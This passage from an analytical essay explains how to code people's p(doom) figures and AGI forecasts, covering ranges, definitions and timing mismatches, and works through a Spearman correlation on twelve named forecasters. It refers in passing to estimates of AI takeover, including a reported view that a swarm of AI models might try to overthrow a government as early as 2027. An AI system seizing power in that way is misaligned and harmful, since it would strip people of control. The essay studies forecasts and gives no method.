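Some figures do not belong to the person or organization beside them. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger was giving his personal view and that Anthropic has not assigned a 10 percent chance to extinction, so a row crediting the company with that figure would be wrong. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are, but he gave no number for any of them. Hinton has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with 99.999 percent confidence, but the website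 of Yudkowsky's book rejects the figure and calls that many nines "an insane degree of confidence".

### Ranges and bounds

Holden Karnofsky, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving have all used the range from 10 to 90 percent, and each meant something different by it.

Karnofsky was writing in August 2022 about a "nearcast", a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon. His range covered the opinions he found reasonable about an AI takeover in that scenario. When he repeated the remark in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on his blog, Cold Takes, he replaced "in this nearcast" with an ellipsis, which removed the condition. He called the range the best he could do then, because he did not think anyone had much sense of how the hopes and challenges balanced. He gave no estimate of his own, so a list should leave the number beside his name blank.

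An interviewer guessed that his own p(doom) was between 10 and 90 percent, and Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." A compiler can record that range as Leike's, but he didn't give its midpoint, 50 percent, as his estimate.

Irving took the midpoint of his own range. A Russian-language news report, Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* ("The threat of humanity's total destruction"), relays his explanation. Some years ago he settled on 10 to 90 percent and did not feel well enough calibrated to narrow it, but he later decided that the honest thing was to take the average. The midpoint rule therefore gives the right answer for Irving, but it is only a guess for Leike and attributes to Karnofsky an opinion he did not express.

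One-sided bounds need a different treatment because they rank a person against only some of the others. Hubinger's ">10%" puts him above the 11 of the other 38 people in the encyclopedia table whose figures go no higher than 10 percent. His position relative to the other 27 is unknown. Replacing the bound with 10 percent would probably rank him too low among them. People who want to convince an audience have a reason to state only a lower bound, since "more than 10 percent" is alarming enough and easier to defend than 40 percent. If worried people do this more often than others, coding each bound at its limit will make them look less worried than they are.

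The entry ">0%" for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis shows only that they rank above Marc Andreessen, who said zero. Replacing it with the midpoint, 50%, would put Altman level with Irving, and replacing it with the lower limit, 0%, would put him level with Andreessen. Altman's and Hassabis's remarks contained no number, so Globaia's approach is better. It puts quotations in a separate band and never converts the strength of someone's language into a position on the scale.

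### The same people under two rules

After throwing out the bad entries, a compiler can still reasonably code the rest in more than one way. Under a broad rule, the compiler might use the person's figure for the widest outcome, prefer independent impressions, and take the midpoint of any range. Under a narrow rule, the compiler might prefer a figure for the death of most or all people, use the all-things-considered view, and take a midpoint only if the range is no more than 20 percentage points wide.

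| Person | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | above 50% | 15% |
| Irving | 50% | 50% |
| Leike | 50% | not placed |
| Christiano | 46% | 20% |
| Hubinger | above 10% | above 10% |

Hinton is the most worried of the first four under the broad rule but ranks below both Irving and Christiano under the narrow one. Their views are the same in both columns, and every value comes from something the person said. A compiler who tried several rules would have a good chance of finding a striking correlation to publish, so compilers have to choose the rule before they calculate the correlation.

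### Whether to use the number at all

Some critics would rather drop p(doom) than code it more carefully. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King objects that the term has many meanings and that the numbers don't show why people disagree. People with different numbers may disagree about whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. King also thinks that explicit probabilities are unpersuasive, because most people find them odd and the claim about AI is odd already. He argues that people managed to warn the world about nuclear war and climate change without centering the discussion on specific probabilities. He also objects that a high p(doom) has become a sign of membership among people who worry about AI.

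King's point about persuasion matters to campaigners but hardly to a compiler. His point about membership is more damaging, because if people adjust their numbers to fit in with a group, the figures in a list reflect their social circle as well as their beliefs, and no coding rule can separate the two. King offers no data on how often this happens, and he labels his essay complete speculation.

Yudkowsky dislikes the term as well. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares a p(doom) to an astrological sign and says most people lack the training to express one meaningfully. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One reply objects that this question doesn't specify whose policy it means, and another asks how small the remaining risk would have to be.

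With his co-author Nate Soares, Yudkowsky also objects to giving a single probability that ignores how society might respond. Suppose Ann thinks that the chance of doom is 60 percent whatever governments do. Ben thinks it is 10 percent if governments halt the most dangerous work and 85 percent if they don't, and he gives them a one-in-three chance of halting it. His overall figure is the same as hers:

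⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 85% = 60%

Ben has a very good reason to campaign for a halt, while Ann has little. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the public will take every high figure to mean what Ann means, give up, and allow a preventable disaster. Ann and Ben would look the same in a compiled list. Collecting separate figures for different responses would fix this, and Christiano's 15 and 50 percent show that it is possible, but few people volunteer such figures in an interview.

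All these objections apply at least as strongly to the words that would replace the numbers. Altman's "big enough to take seriously" could mean 1 percent or 40. The writer who posted Yudkowsky's thread recommends rough ranges over phrases such as "probably" and "very unlikely", because people mean different things by them. On the podcast *Doom Debates*, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1 percent. Both might have agreed that the risk deserved serious thought, and a list of quotations could have grouped them together.

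*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post by someone whose own figure is about 80 percent, treats the number as a quick way to find out what to discuss next. If an employee of an AI company also says 80 percent, the useful conversation is about what to do. If the employee says less than 1 percent, the two disagree about whether there is a serious danger. The writer assumes that anyone who gives such a low figure probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". That is unfair to people who know the arguments and reject them, but even without that assumption, the question separates people who see a serious danger from those who don't.

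Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, says the question yields only about one bit of information, namely whether someone's answer falls between 10 and 90 percent or confidently outside that range. A compiler could therefore sort people into three bands: below 10 percent, 10 to 90, and above 90. This would lose little real information within the middle band. Christiano said that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, so the gap between his 46 and Irving's 50 isn't meaningful. Irving and Christiano, and almost certainly Hinton, would also fall in the same band under either of the two rules. But more than half of the encyclopedia's 39 people would be in the middle band, and a rank correlation can't use differences between tied people.

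## Turning an AGI forecast into a date and matching it in time

Coding an AGI date takes interpretation, even though a year leaves less room for it than "doom" does. Depending on the wording, the year may be someone's median date or only the earliest year they can imagine, and two people who both say 2028 may mean different things by AGI. The date also has to come from about the same time as the p(doom) it is paired with. People change their minds about both, so a pair made from remarks several years apart may combine views that the person never held together.

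### One forecast, five possible dates

In 2011 an interviewer on LessWrong asked Shane Legg by what years he expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming favorable politics and economics and no wars or disasters. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Few people on the lists have given such a full forecast.

Legg could have summed this up by saying that human-level AI might arrive as early as 2018, that it was as likely as not by 2028, or that he would be surprised to be still waiting in 2050. All three would have been true, but only 2028 is a median date. His most likely year was different again. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast on his blog as a log-normal distribution, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly, and his interview answers fit that shape well. They put the wait at 7, 17 and 39 years. The spread of the curve,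 σ, follows from the first and last of these, since the 10 and 90 percent points of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations from its middle:

σ = ln(39/7) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 0.67

most likely wait = 17 × e^(−σ²) ≈ 11 years

mean wait = 17 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 21 years

The interview implies a most likely year of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. The curve on his blog was narrower, with a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Most AGI forecasts probably also have a long tail of later dates, because AGI can't arrive before today but could easily arrive fifty years later than expected. The most likely year then comes before the median, and the median before the mean.

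Boys Who Cried AI, a website that logs predictions about AI and marks those whose dates have passed, has no consistent rule for choosing a year when a forecast gives more than one. Its Shane Legg page lists 2018 as his predicted arrival date and counts the prediction as wrong, although he gave that date only a 10 percent chance. For Demis Hassabis, who spoke in 2024 of a "five- to ten-year kind of time frame", the site gives the last year of the range, 2034. For the journalist Kevin Roose it gives 2026, although he said "probably in 2026 or 2027". Roose was also predicting that AI companies would claim to have built AGI, which they could do without having built it. The words the site attributes to Legg don't appear in the interview it cites, so its other quotations need checking before anyone relies on them.

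With that caution, the site is a good source of examples of how people phrase these forecasts:

| Wording | What it says about the median date | Speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "could come as early as 2026" | later than 2026, by an unknown amount | Dario Amodei, 2024 |
| "less than five years from now" | probably no later than 2025 | Elon Musk, 2020 |
| "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | no later than 2000 | I. J. Good, mathematician, 1965 |
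| "surprised if it took more than fifteen years" | earlier than 2020, by an unknown amount | Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing, 2005 |
| 50 percent by 2028 | 2028 | Shane Legg, 2011 |

Only the last wording gives a median date. The others give bounds, which a compiler can treat like the one-sided p(doom)s.

### What is supposed to arrive

Legg still gives 2028, but now for a more precisely defined event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarizes an interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry in which he gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal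 AGI arrives in 2028. Anyone who lists him under "AGI" has to choose between the two, and the choice can change his date by up to six years.

Legg also distinguished between achieving AGI and deploying it. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he stood by his 50-50 forecast for 2028 at the South by Southwest festival but thought practical deployment was "decades away", because the systems would have to become cheaper and robotics would have to mature. An economist who dates AGI by its effect on employment might agree with Legg and still give a date in the 2040s.

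Survey answers depend heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, compares two answers from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that sound almost alike to most readers. Even with one definition, changing how the question was framed moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked the facts.) No one has run a similar test on podcast guests, but there is no obvious reason why they would be less sensitive to how the question is asked.

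Some people think AGI is already here. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed it had. For someone who accepts those claims, the AGI date is in the past. Their p(doom) can't usefully be conditional on AGI, and their AGI date can't be used to infer how long they think humanity has left to prepare for superintelligence.

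### Five people whose dates have moved

The middle of Hassabis's forecast range for AGI moved about four years earlier in less than a year. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he said about 2030, perhaps sooner. Later that year he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could come in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces these changes, though its headline gives only the earlier year. Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his dates may lean early when he addresses a wide audience.

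Musk's dates have moved the other way. In the quotations on Boys Who Cried AI, he said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In 2026 he said that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of all human intelligence by 2031. Someone who recorded 2025 from the first remark and 2031 from the second would conclude that he had postponed AGI by six years, but his forecasts for all humans combined differ by only two years, and each time he put the event five years away.

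El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's table lists Yann LeCun's date as 2040–2050 or later, but his own words can suggest a much earlier one. In October 2024 he wrote on social media that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and added that it could take much longer. "If not a decade" points to about 2034, but the possibility of a much longer wait would push his median date later, by an amount he didn't state. His better-known claim, that large language models will not lead to human-level AI, is about the method and gives no year.

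Critics of Amodei say that his AGI is always two to three years away. The charge is easy to test, because he has made several public forecasts in fairly careful words:

| Date | What he was forecasting | How he put it | Calendar years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation | could happen in two or three years | 2025–2026 |
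| October 2024 | "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | AI that gradually becomes better than people at almost everything | relatively confident, over the next two or three years | 2027–2028 |
| January 2026 | powerful AI | could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further | 2027 at the earliest |

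The first and third rows do not show one forecast slipping, although the phrase reappears after 17 months with later years attached. In 2023 Amodei used it for something much more modest, which chatbots have arguably since achieved. The second and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because both concern powerful AI. Between them, the earliest year moved from 2026 to 2027 over 15 months, which is a real slip but much smaller than the charge implies. A better criticism is that "could come as early as" is almost impossible to prove wrong. It also does not give a median date, so the 2026–2027 that El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list for him does not belong in a column of medians.

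The title *AI 2027* makes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast easy to misdate. He and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025, and Boys Who Cried AI logs it as a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. His own median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by late 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In April 2026 he moved his dates earlier, and his median for an automated coder, an AI system that could replace all the programmers at an AI company, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mid-2028 would be too early to use as his AGI date, because he expects automated coders to speed up the research that leads to AGI.

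Meanwhile his p(doom) has hardly changed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him at 70 percent in 2023, and the encyclopedia table lists 70 to 80 percent from a podcast released on the day *AI 2027* came out. His best-matched statements are therefore a p(doom) of 70 to 80 percent and a median of 2028, both from April 2025. Pairing that p(doom) with 2027 would use the date in a story's title instead of his median.

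### Legg's figure from 2011

Legg's p(doom), about 5 to 50 percent, comes from the same 2011 interview as his three dates. The May 2025 date beside it in the encyclopedia table is when an editor retrieved the web page. Sorting the table by date would put Legg among the more recent entries, ahead of Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike, although his remark is the oldest dated one there.

The interviewer had asked Legg how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended on the definitions and that extinction would probably happen eventually. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The figure is old and tentative, and it is conditional on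 human-level AI and probably on somebody building it badly.

His forecast of when AGI will arrive stayed steady for the next 15 years. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported the same 50-50 chance by 2028 from a podcast in 2023, and he repeated it in 2024. On September 16, 2026, CNA reported that he remained "comfortable" with it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that he moved his timeline "forward" on November 25, which could mean earlier or later. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, amid a run of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI.

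| When he said it | What he was forecasting | Chance by 2028 | Years to 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | human-level machine intelligence | 50% | 17 |
| 2023 | AGI | 50% | 5 |
| 2024 | AGI, before practical deployment | 50% | 4 |
| September 2026 | minimal AGI | 50% | 2 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 65% | 2 |

The new figure is a probability for a fixed year, so a compiler has to work out the median date. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year and the chance is the same every month, 65 percent over 25 months puts the median in about April 2028. If it means by the start of 2028, the median is about August 2027. This eight-month difference is large for a median only one or two years away, though it would matter little if the forecast put AGI decades away.

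Legg does not seem to have given a new p(doom) with the new date. In September he warned that AI must not outpace safety controls, but CNA's account of the interview includes no probability of catastrophe. Pairing the encyclopedia's 5 to 50 percent with his 2026 forecast would therefore combine a date with a guess about risk he made in 2011, when the technology was very different.

The mistake makes almost no difference in calendar years, because the wrong pair and the right one both put 5 to 50 percent beside roughly 2028. But his position relative to other forecasters has changed. He recalled in 2024 that the prevailing belief in 2011 was that AGI lay 50 to 100 years off, if it was possible at all, so his date was then among the earliest. By late 2026 Hassabis was giving the same years, and Musk had been giving earlier ones for some time.

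### When the p(doom) is the part that moved

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a more extreme case than Legg because his estimate of the risk itself changed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his 2023 statement that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. His odds of doom therefore rose at least sixteenfold, from about 1:4 to more than 4:1. The earlier figure would put him level with Yoshua Bengio, and the later one puts him near the top of the encyclopedia table.

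We know about Hendrycks's 20 percent only because he mentioned it. Other people may have moved just as far without saying so, and their entries would look as settled as Kokotajlo's. Hendrycks was also recalling an opinion from two years before, and people's memories of their own past beliefs are unreliable. His current estimate could be higher or lower than the one he gave in 2023, so pairing ">80%" with a date he gives in 2026 would be unjustified unless he confirms the figure.

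Paul Christiano's statements show the problem with pairing a doom probability and an AGI date from different years. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. That October he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15 percent chance by 2030, and a 40 percent chance by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star. This put his median date for that very demanding milestone after 2040. In his November 2026 lectures he expected much faster progress within a year or two, and thought that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 and might succeed.

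| Source of the two figures | Chance of AI takeover | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both from 2023 | 22% | after 2040 |
| Risk from 2023, date from 2026 | 22% | 2027 at the earliest |
| Both from the 2026 lectures | about 50%, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | 2027 at the earliest |

Christiano probably never held the two views in the middle row at the same time. Together they make him look fairly calm about something that might be only months away, but in 2023 he thought it was distant, and in 2026 he considered the risk exceptionally high. On a list, the middle row would count as evidence against a link between early dates and high p(doom), while the other two rows would count as evidence for one.

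Taking both figures from the lectures matches them in time, but two problems remain. The later figure is conditional, which may explain much of the apparent rise from 22 to 50 percent. And 2027 is an "as early as" date for an attempted takeover, not a date for AGI. A careful compiler would enter the lectures as a conditional p(doom) with no median date. Readers of the lectures can at least see these limitations, whereas a joined list would show only 22 percent and 2027.

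### Calendar years or years remaining

A list can record an AGI forecast as a calendar year or as the number of years remaining when the person spoke. Both give the same order if everyone spoke in the same month, but the order can differ if people spoke years apart. For example, Legg's 2011 forecast of 2028 is for an earlier year than Musk's 2026 forecast of 2031, but Legg's date was 17 years away when he spoke and Musk's was five.

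Years remaining seems the better measure for a list that spans many years, because a p(doom) is partly a judgement about whether there is enough time to make AI safe. Legg's forecast in 2011 left 17 years for that, however few remain now. But the measure can hide a delay when someone repeats the same phrase. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in 2024 and again in December 2025, so his years remaining hadn't changed, although the calendar years had moved later by a year or more. Legg kept the same calendar year while his years remaining fell from 17 to 2. If compilers record the date of every remark, they can calculate both measures, and readers can tell a forecast that keeps moving later from one that is getting closer.

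### The maximum gap

Two statements can reasonably form a pair if the person made them no more than six months apart and did not publicly revise either one in between. Ideally, both come from the same interview or essay. The six-month limit is a judgement, but the cases above give some idea of how much error a longer one could allow. Hendrycks's p(doom) rose by at least 30 percentage points a year on average, so a one-year limit could have paired a date with a p(doom) that was off by 30 points. The condition about revisions is needed because even six months can be too long. Hassabis cut about three years from his forecast between December 2025 and May 2026, and Legg changed his within ten weeks.

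Each statement takes the date on which the person spoke or wrote, not the date of a news story or the day an editor opened the page. If nobody can establish that date, the statement stays out of the main calculation. This excludes the undated rows in the encyclopedia table until someone traces the original remarks. Kokotajlo's pair from April 2025 and Bengio's from July 2023 are well within the limit, since each man gave both halves at about the same time. The gap between Christiano's two statements from 2023 is almost exactly at the limit. Legg's pair qualifies only with his 2011 date, so it records what he thought in 2011. If too few pairs qualify, a compiler can repeat the calculation with a limit of one year and publish both results, with the gap in months beside each name.

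## Computing the correlation: a worked example

Nobody seems to have published a correlation between named people's p(doom)s and their AGI dates, so the calculation below is original and only illustrative. For 12 people, it gives a rank correlation of −0.23, meaning those who expected AGI sooner tended slightly toward higher probabilities of doom. Without Yann LeCun, the correlation is close to zero.

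### Twelve pairs

Each person stated his p(doom) and his AGI date no more than a year apart. A six-month limit would have excluded Dario Amodei and Vitalik Buterin, whose statements are about eight and seven months apart, respectively. The p(doom) is the figure the person calls his own or, if he gave several without choosing one, his figure for an existential catastrophe. For ranges, the calculation uses the midpoint. Because the statements run from 2011 to 2026, each AGI date is converted to the number of years from when the person gave it.

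The best pairs come from people who gave both figures at once. In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander listed his beliefs about AI in an essay, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, because someone had misread them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. His p(doom) is 20 percent. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time, which on a simple calculation would lower his p(doom) to 12 percent. He keeps it at 20, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger. He also admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

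Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave both figures in a podcast interview in July 2025. According to the machine-made transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he put the chance of an existential or extremely bad outcome "somewhere between 0 and 10%" and the median date for "some kind of superintelligence" at 2028. He uses the term for something close to what other people call AGI. His test is whether, in enough different jobs, employers who have tried out an AI agent for a month or more choose to hire it without realizing it is a machine. The podcast's page on Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI*, gives the date as 2027–2028.

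Buterin's pair is weaker because it uses only his earliest date. Bitcoinist reported that he wrote of a world where superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. The table includes him at five years, and a later check removes him.

| Person | AGI forecast | p(doom) | Where the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | AI probably smarter than any single human next year (2024) | 10–20% (2024) | Boys Who Cried AI; Growiec and Prettner |
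| Dario Amodei | relatively confident of AI better than people at almost everything in two or three years (January 2025) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | public forecast; interview with Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving | superintelligence in roughly two to three years (2026) | "about a 50% chance we all die" (2026) | his own writing |
| Benjamin Mann | 50% chance of superintelligence by 2028 (July 2025) | 0–10% (July 2025) | *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* |
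| Daniel Kokotajlo | median of 2028 (April 2025) | 70–80% (April 2025) | statements at the release of *AI 2027* |
| Vitalik Buterin | superintelligence in as little as five years (by January 2025) | 12% (August 2025) | Bitcoinist; *Doom Debates* |
| Scott Alexander | 50% chance by 2034 (June 2026) | 20% (June 2026) | Astral Codex Ten |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade (July 2023) | about 20% (July 2023) | one interview, cited in the encyclopedia table |
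| Yann LeCun | several years if not a decade, perhaps much longer (October 2024) | less likely than an asteroid wiping us out (reported April 2024) | social media post; encyclopedia table |
| Shane Legg | 50% chance by 2028 (2011) | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" (2011) | LessWrong interview |
| Paul Christiano | 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere (October 2023) | 46% (April 2023) | podcast with Dwarkesh Patel; his own post |
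| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% chance by 2070 of advanced AI that can plan and act strategically (2021) | about 5% by 2070 (2021) | his own report, in AI Impacts' table |

Several of these rows don't strictly follow the rules. LeCun compared the risk to an asteroid, and a list maker converted that to "<0.01%", but any reasonable conversion would rank him last. Christiano's date is for something much harder to achieve than AGI, so his AGI date could be a good deal earlier than the one in the table. Legg's p(doom) assumes that human-level AI exists. Carlsmith gave no median, but if the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 65 percent over 49 years, the median is about 32 years away, around 2053.

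### Who had to be left out

Geoffrey Hinton is the most obvious absence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane give his AGI date as 2028–2030 but don't give the remark it came from. Scott Aaronson, Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy all have a p(doom) in the encyclopedia table, but none has an AGI date there or in the date lists. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have given dates but no probability.

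Skeptics' p(doom) figures were particularly hard to pair with AGI dates. The economist Robin Hanson put his below 1 percent in a debate with Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, but he can't be ranked without an AGI date. Marc Andreessen, whose p(doom) is zero, can't be ranked for the same reason.

Remarks by two other guests on Shapira's podcast could be mistaken for AGI dates. Emad Mostaque has a p(doom) of 50 percent and, according to Shapira in *Doom Debates!*, believes we have less than 1,000 days to get our act together. That is a deadline for action, and AGI could arrive well after it. Asked whether he basically did not expect AGI by 2040, the science educator Justin Helps told Shapira that current AI seemed a long way from "playing the universe like a video game", which suggests a late date but doesn't confirm the year. His 95 percent p(doom) is also conditional on AI becoming able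 to kill us.

### The arithmetic

The first step is to rank the 12 people by how far away they thought AGI was, from nearest to furthest, and separately by p(doom), from lowest to highest. People with the same value each get the average of the places they occupy. Amodei and Irving, for example, occupy second and third place in the date ranking, so each gets 2.5.

LeCun, Legg, Christiano and Carlsmith all count as "more than ten years". LeCun's "much longer" could mean 15 years or 50, so he can't be placed above or below the other three. All four share places 9 to 12, so each gets a rank of 10.5.

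The average rank in each column is 6.5. The last column is the product of a person's two ranks after subtracting 6.5 from each. For Musk, this is (1 − 6.5) × (5 − 6.5) = 8.25.

| Person | Years away | Date rank | p(doom) | Doom rank | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | 1 | 1 | 15% | 5 | 8.25 |
| Amodei | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 8 | −6 |
| Irving | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 11 | −18 |
| Mann | 3 | 4.5 | 5% | 2.5 | 8 |
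| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4.5 | 75% | 12 | −11 |
| Buterin | 5 or more | 6 | 12% | 4 | 1.25 |
| Alexander | 8 | 7 | 20% | 6.5 | 0 |
| Bengio | 10 | 8 | 20% | 6.5 | 0 |
| LeCun | more than 10 | 10.5 | near 0 | 1 | −22 |
| Legg | 17 | 10.5 | 27.5% | 9 | 10 |
| Christiano | more than 17 | 10.5 | 46% | 10 | 14 |
| Carlsmith | about 32 | 10.5 | 5% | 2.5 | −16 |

The products add up to −31.5. The squared distances from 6.5 add up to 137 for the date ranks and 142 for the doom ranks. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation of the two sets of ranks:

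ρ = −31.5 / √(137 × 142) ≈ −0.23

Many textbooks give a shortcut formula that uses only the difference between each person's two ranks. It assumes no ties, and here it would give −0.20.

The product is negative when a person's answers fit the idea that early dates go with high p(doom), and positive otherwise. Irving and Kokotajlo have negative products because they expected AGI soon and gave high figures. LeCun and Carlsmith do too, because they expected it later and gave low figures. The products are positive for Christiano and Legg, who expected long waits but gave fairly high figures, and for Musk and Mann, who expected short waits but gave fairly low ones.

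### How the result changes

Each row below makes one change to the original calculation and leaves everything else alone.

| Change | People | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | −0.23 |
| Upper ends of the p(doom) ranges | 12 | −0.27 |
| Calendar years instead of years away | 12 | −0.28 |
| Other quotes for Musk and Christiano | 12 | −0.38 |
| Other quotes for Kokotajlo and Alexander | 12 | −0.19 |
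| No company leaders (Musk, Amodei, Mann, Legg) | 8 | −0.65 |
| No safety researchers (Irving, Kokotajlo, Christiano, Carlsmith) | 8 | +0.05 |
| No LeCun | 11 | −0.07 |
| Only people whose remarks point to a particular year or narrow range | 8 | +0.10 |

Using the upper ends of ranges barely changes the result, because most people gave a single figure or a narrow range. Legg's figure does rise from 27.5 to 50 percent, the same as Irving's.

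The choice of quotes affects the coefficient more. Using Musk's 2029 date for AI smarter than all humans combined moves his forecast from one year away to five. Using Christiano's figure for an AI takeover alone lowers his probability from 46 percent to 22 percent. Together, these two replacements change the coefficient from −0.23 to −0.38.

A different pair of replacements weakens it to −0.19. For Kokotajlo, the new date is 2029, from the summary of an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded with him in September 2025. For Alexander, the new figure is a wider kind of doom. His 20 percent is the chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, Astral Codex Ten gives a further 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence:

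0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

This is very close to Christiano's 46 percent, and Alexander's 20 percent is just as close to Christiano's 22. The two men seem to agree about both kinds of doom. The original table puts them 26 points apart only because Alexander calls one of his figures his p(doom) and Christiano doesn't.

The correlation stays negative under every change of wording, but it turns slightly positive when the four safety researchers are removed. LeCun alone accounts for most of the original result. The last row removes LeCun, Buterin, Christiano and Carlsmith, whose AGI dates are all bounds or estimates from bounds. The correlation among the remaining eight people is small and positive, so the negative sign depends on the least precise dates in the table.

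Adding people can have as large an effect. If Helps were on the list with a late date and 95 percent, the coefficient would change to −0.04. Adding Hinton with the second-hand date would make little difference. The coefficient would be −0.22 with his probability at 15 percent, or −0.25 with his independent impression of more than 50 percent, if that ranked between Irving's figure and Kokotajlo's.

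### The pattern by group

On a scatter plot, these points would not look much like a line. The five people who expected AGI within about three years gave p(doom)s from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 25. The three in the middle gave 12 to 20 percent, with a median of 20. The four who expected to wait more than ten years gave figures from near zero to 46 percent, with a median of about 16. The medians fall in the expected order, but they differ little compared with the spread inside the first and last groups.

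The company leaders mostly fit the description of early dates with moderate p(doom). Musk, Amodei and Mann expected very capable AI within three years and gave p(doom) figures of 5 to 25 percent. Legg's p(doom) is similar, but he gave his date in 2011, when it was 17 years away. He fits the description only if dates are compared by calendar year, since he and Mann both gave 2028.

Irving and Kokotajlo expected AGI about as soon as Amodei and Mann did, but their p(doom)s are 50 and 75 percent. Removing the company leaders strengthens the correlation so much because it leaves only these two worried safety researchers with very early dates. The safety researchers also differ among themselves, since Christiano and Carlsmith both gave late dates but only Christiano gave a high p(doom).

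We can't test the corresponding claim about skeptics with this table, because LeCun is the only skeptic in it. He combines a late AGI date with a very low p(doom), but other skeptics may not. Those with no traced AGI date might expect AGI late, or they might expect it soon and think it will be safe.

Surveys give some indirect evidence. 80,000 Hours reports that company leaders expect AGI in two to five years, much sooner than published AI researchers do, and the tournament superforecasters gave the latest dates. The researchers' median p(doom) of 5 percent is at or below the figures from all four leaders in the table, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is lower still. So the groups with later dates also had lower p(doom)s, as the simple story predicts. But the questions used different definitions and time horizons, and later dates can go with lower p(doom)s across three groups even if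 they don't among the people within each group.

### How little 12 people can settle

Even if these 12 people were a random sample from some larger population, the true correlation in that population could be very different from −0.23. A standard approximation gives a range of plausible values. It first stretches the coefficient onto a scale where the sampling error is roughly the same everywhere:

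z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≈ −0.23

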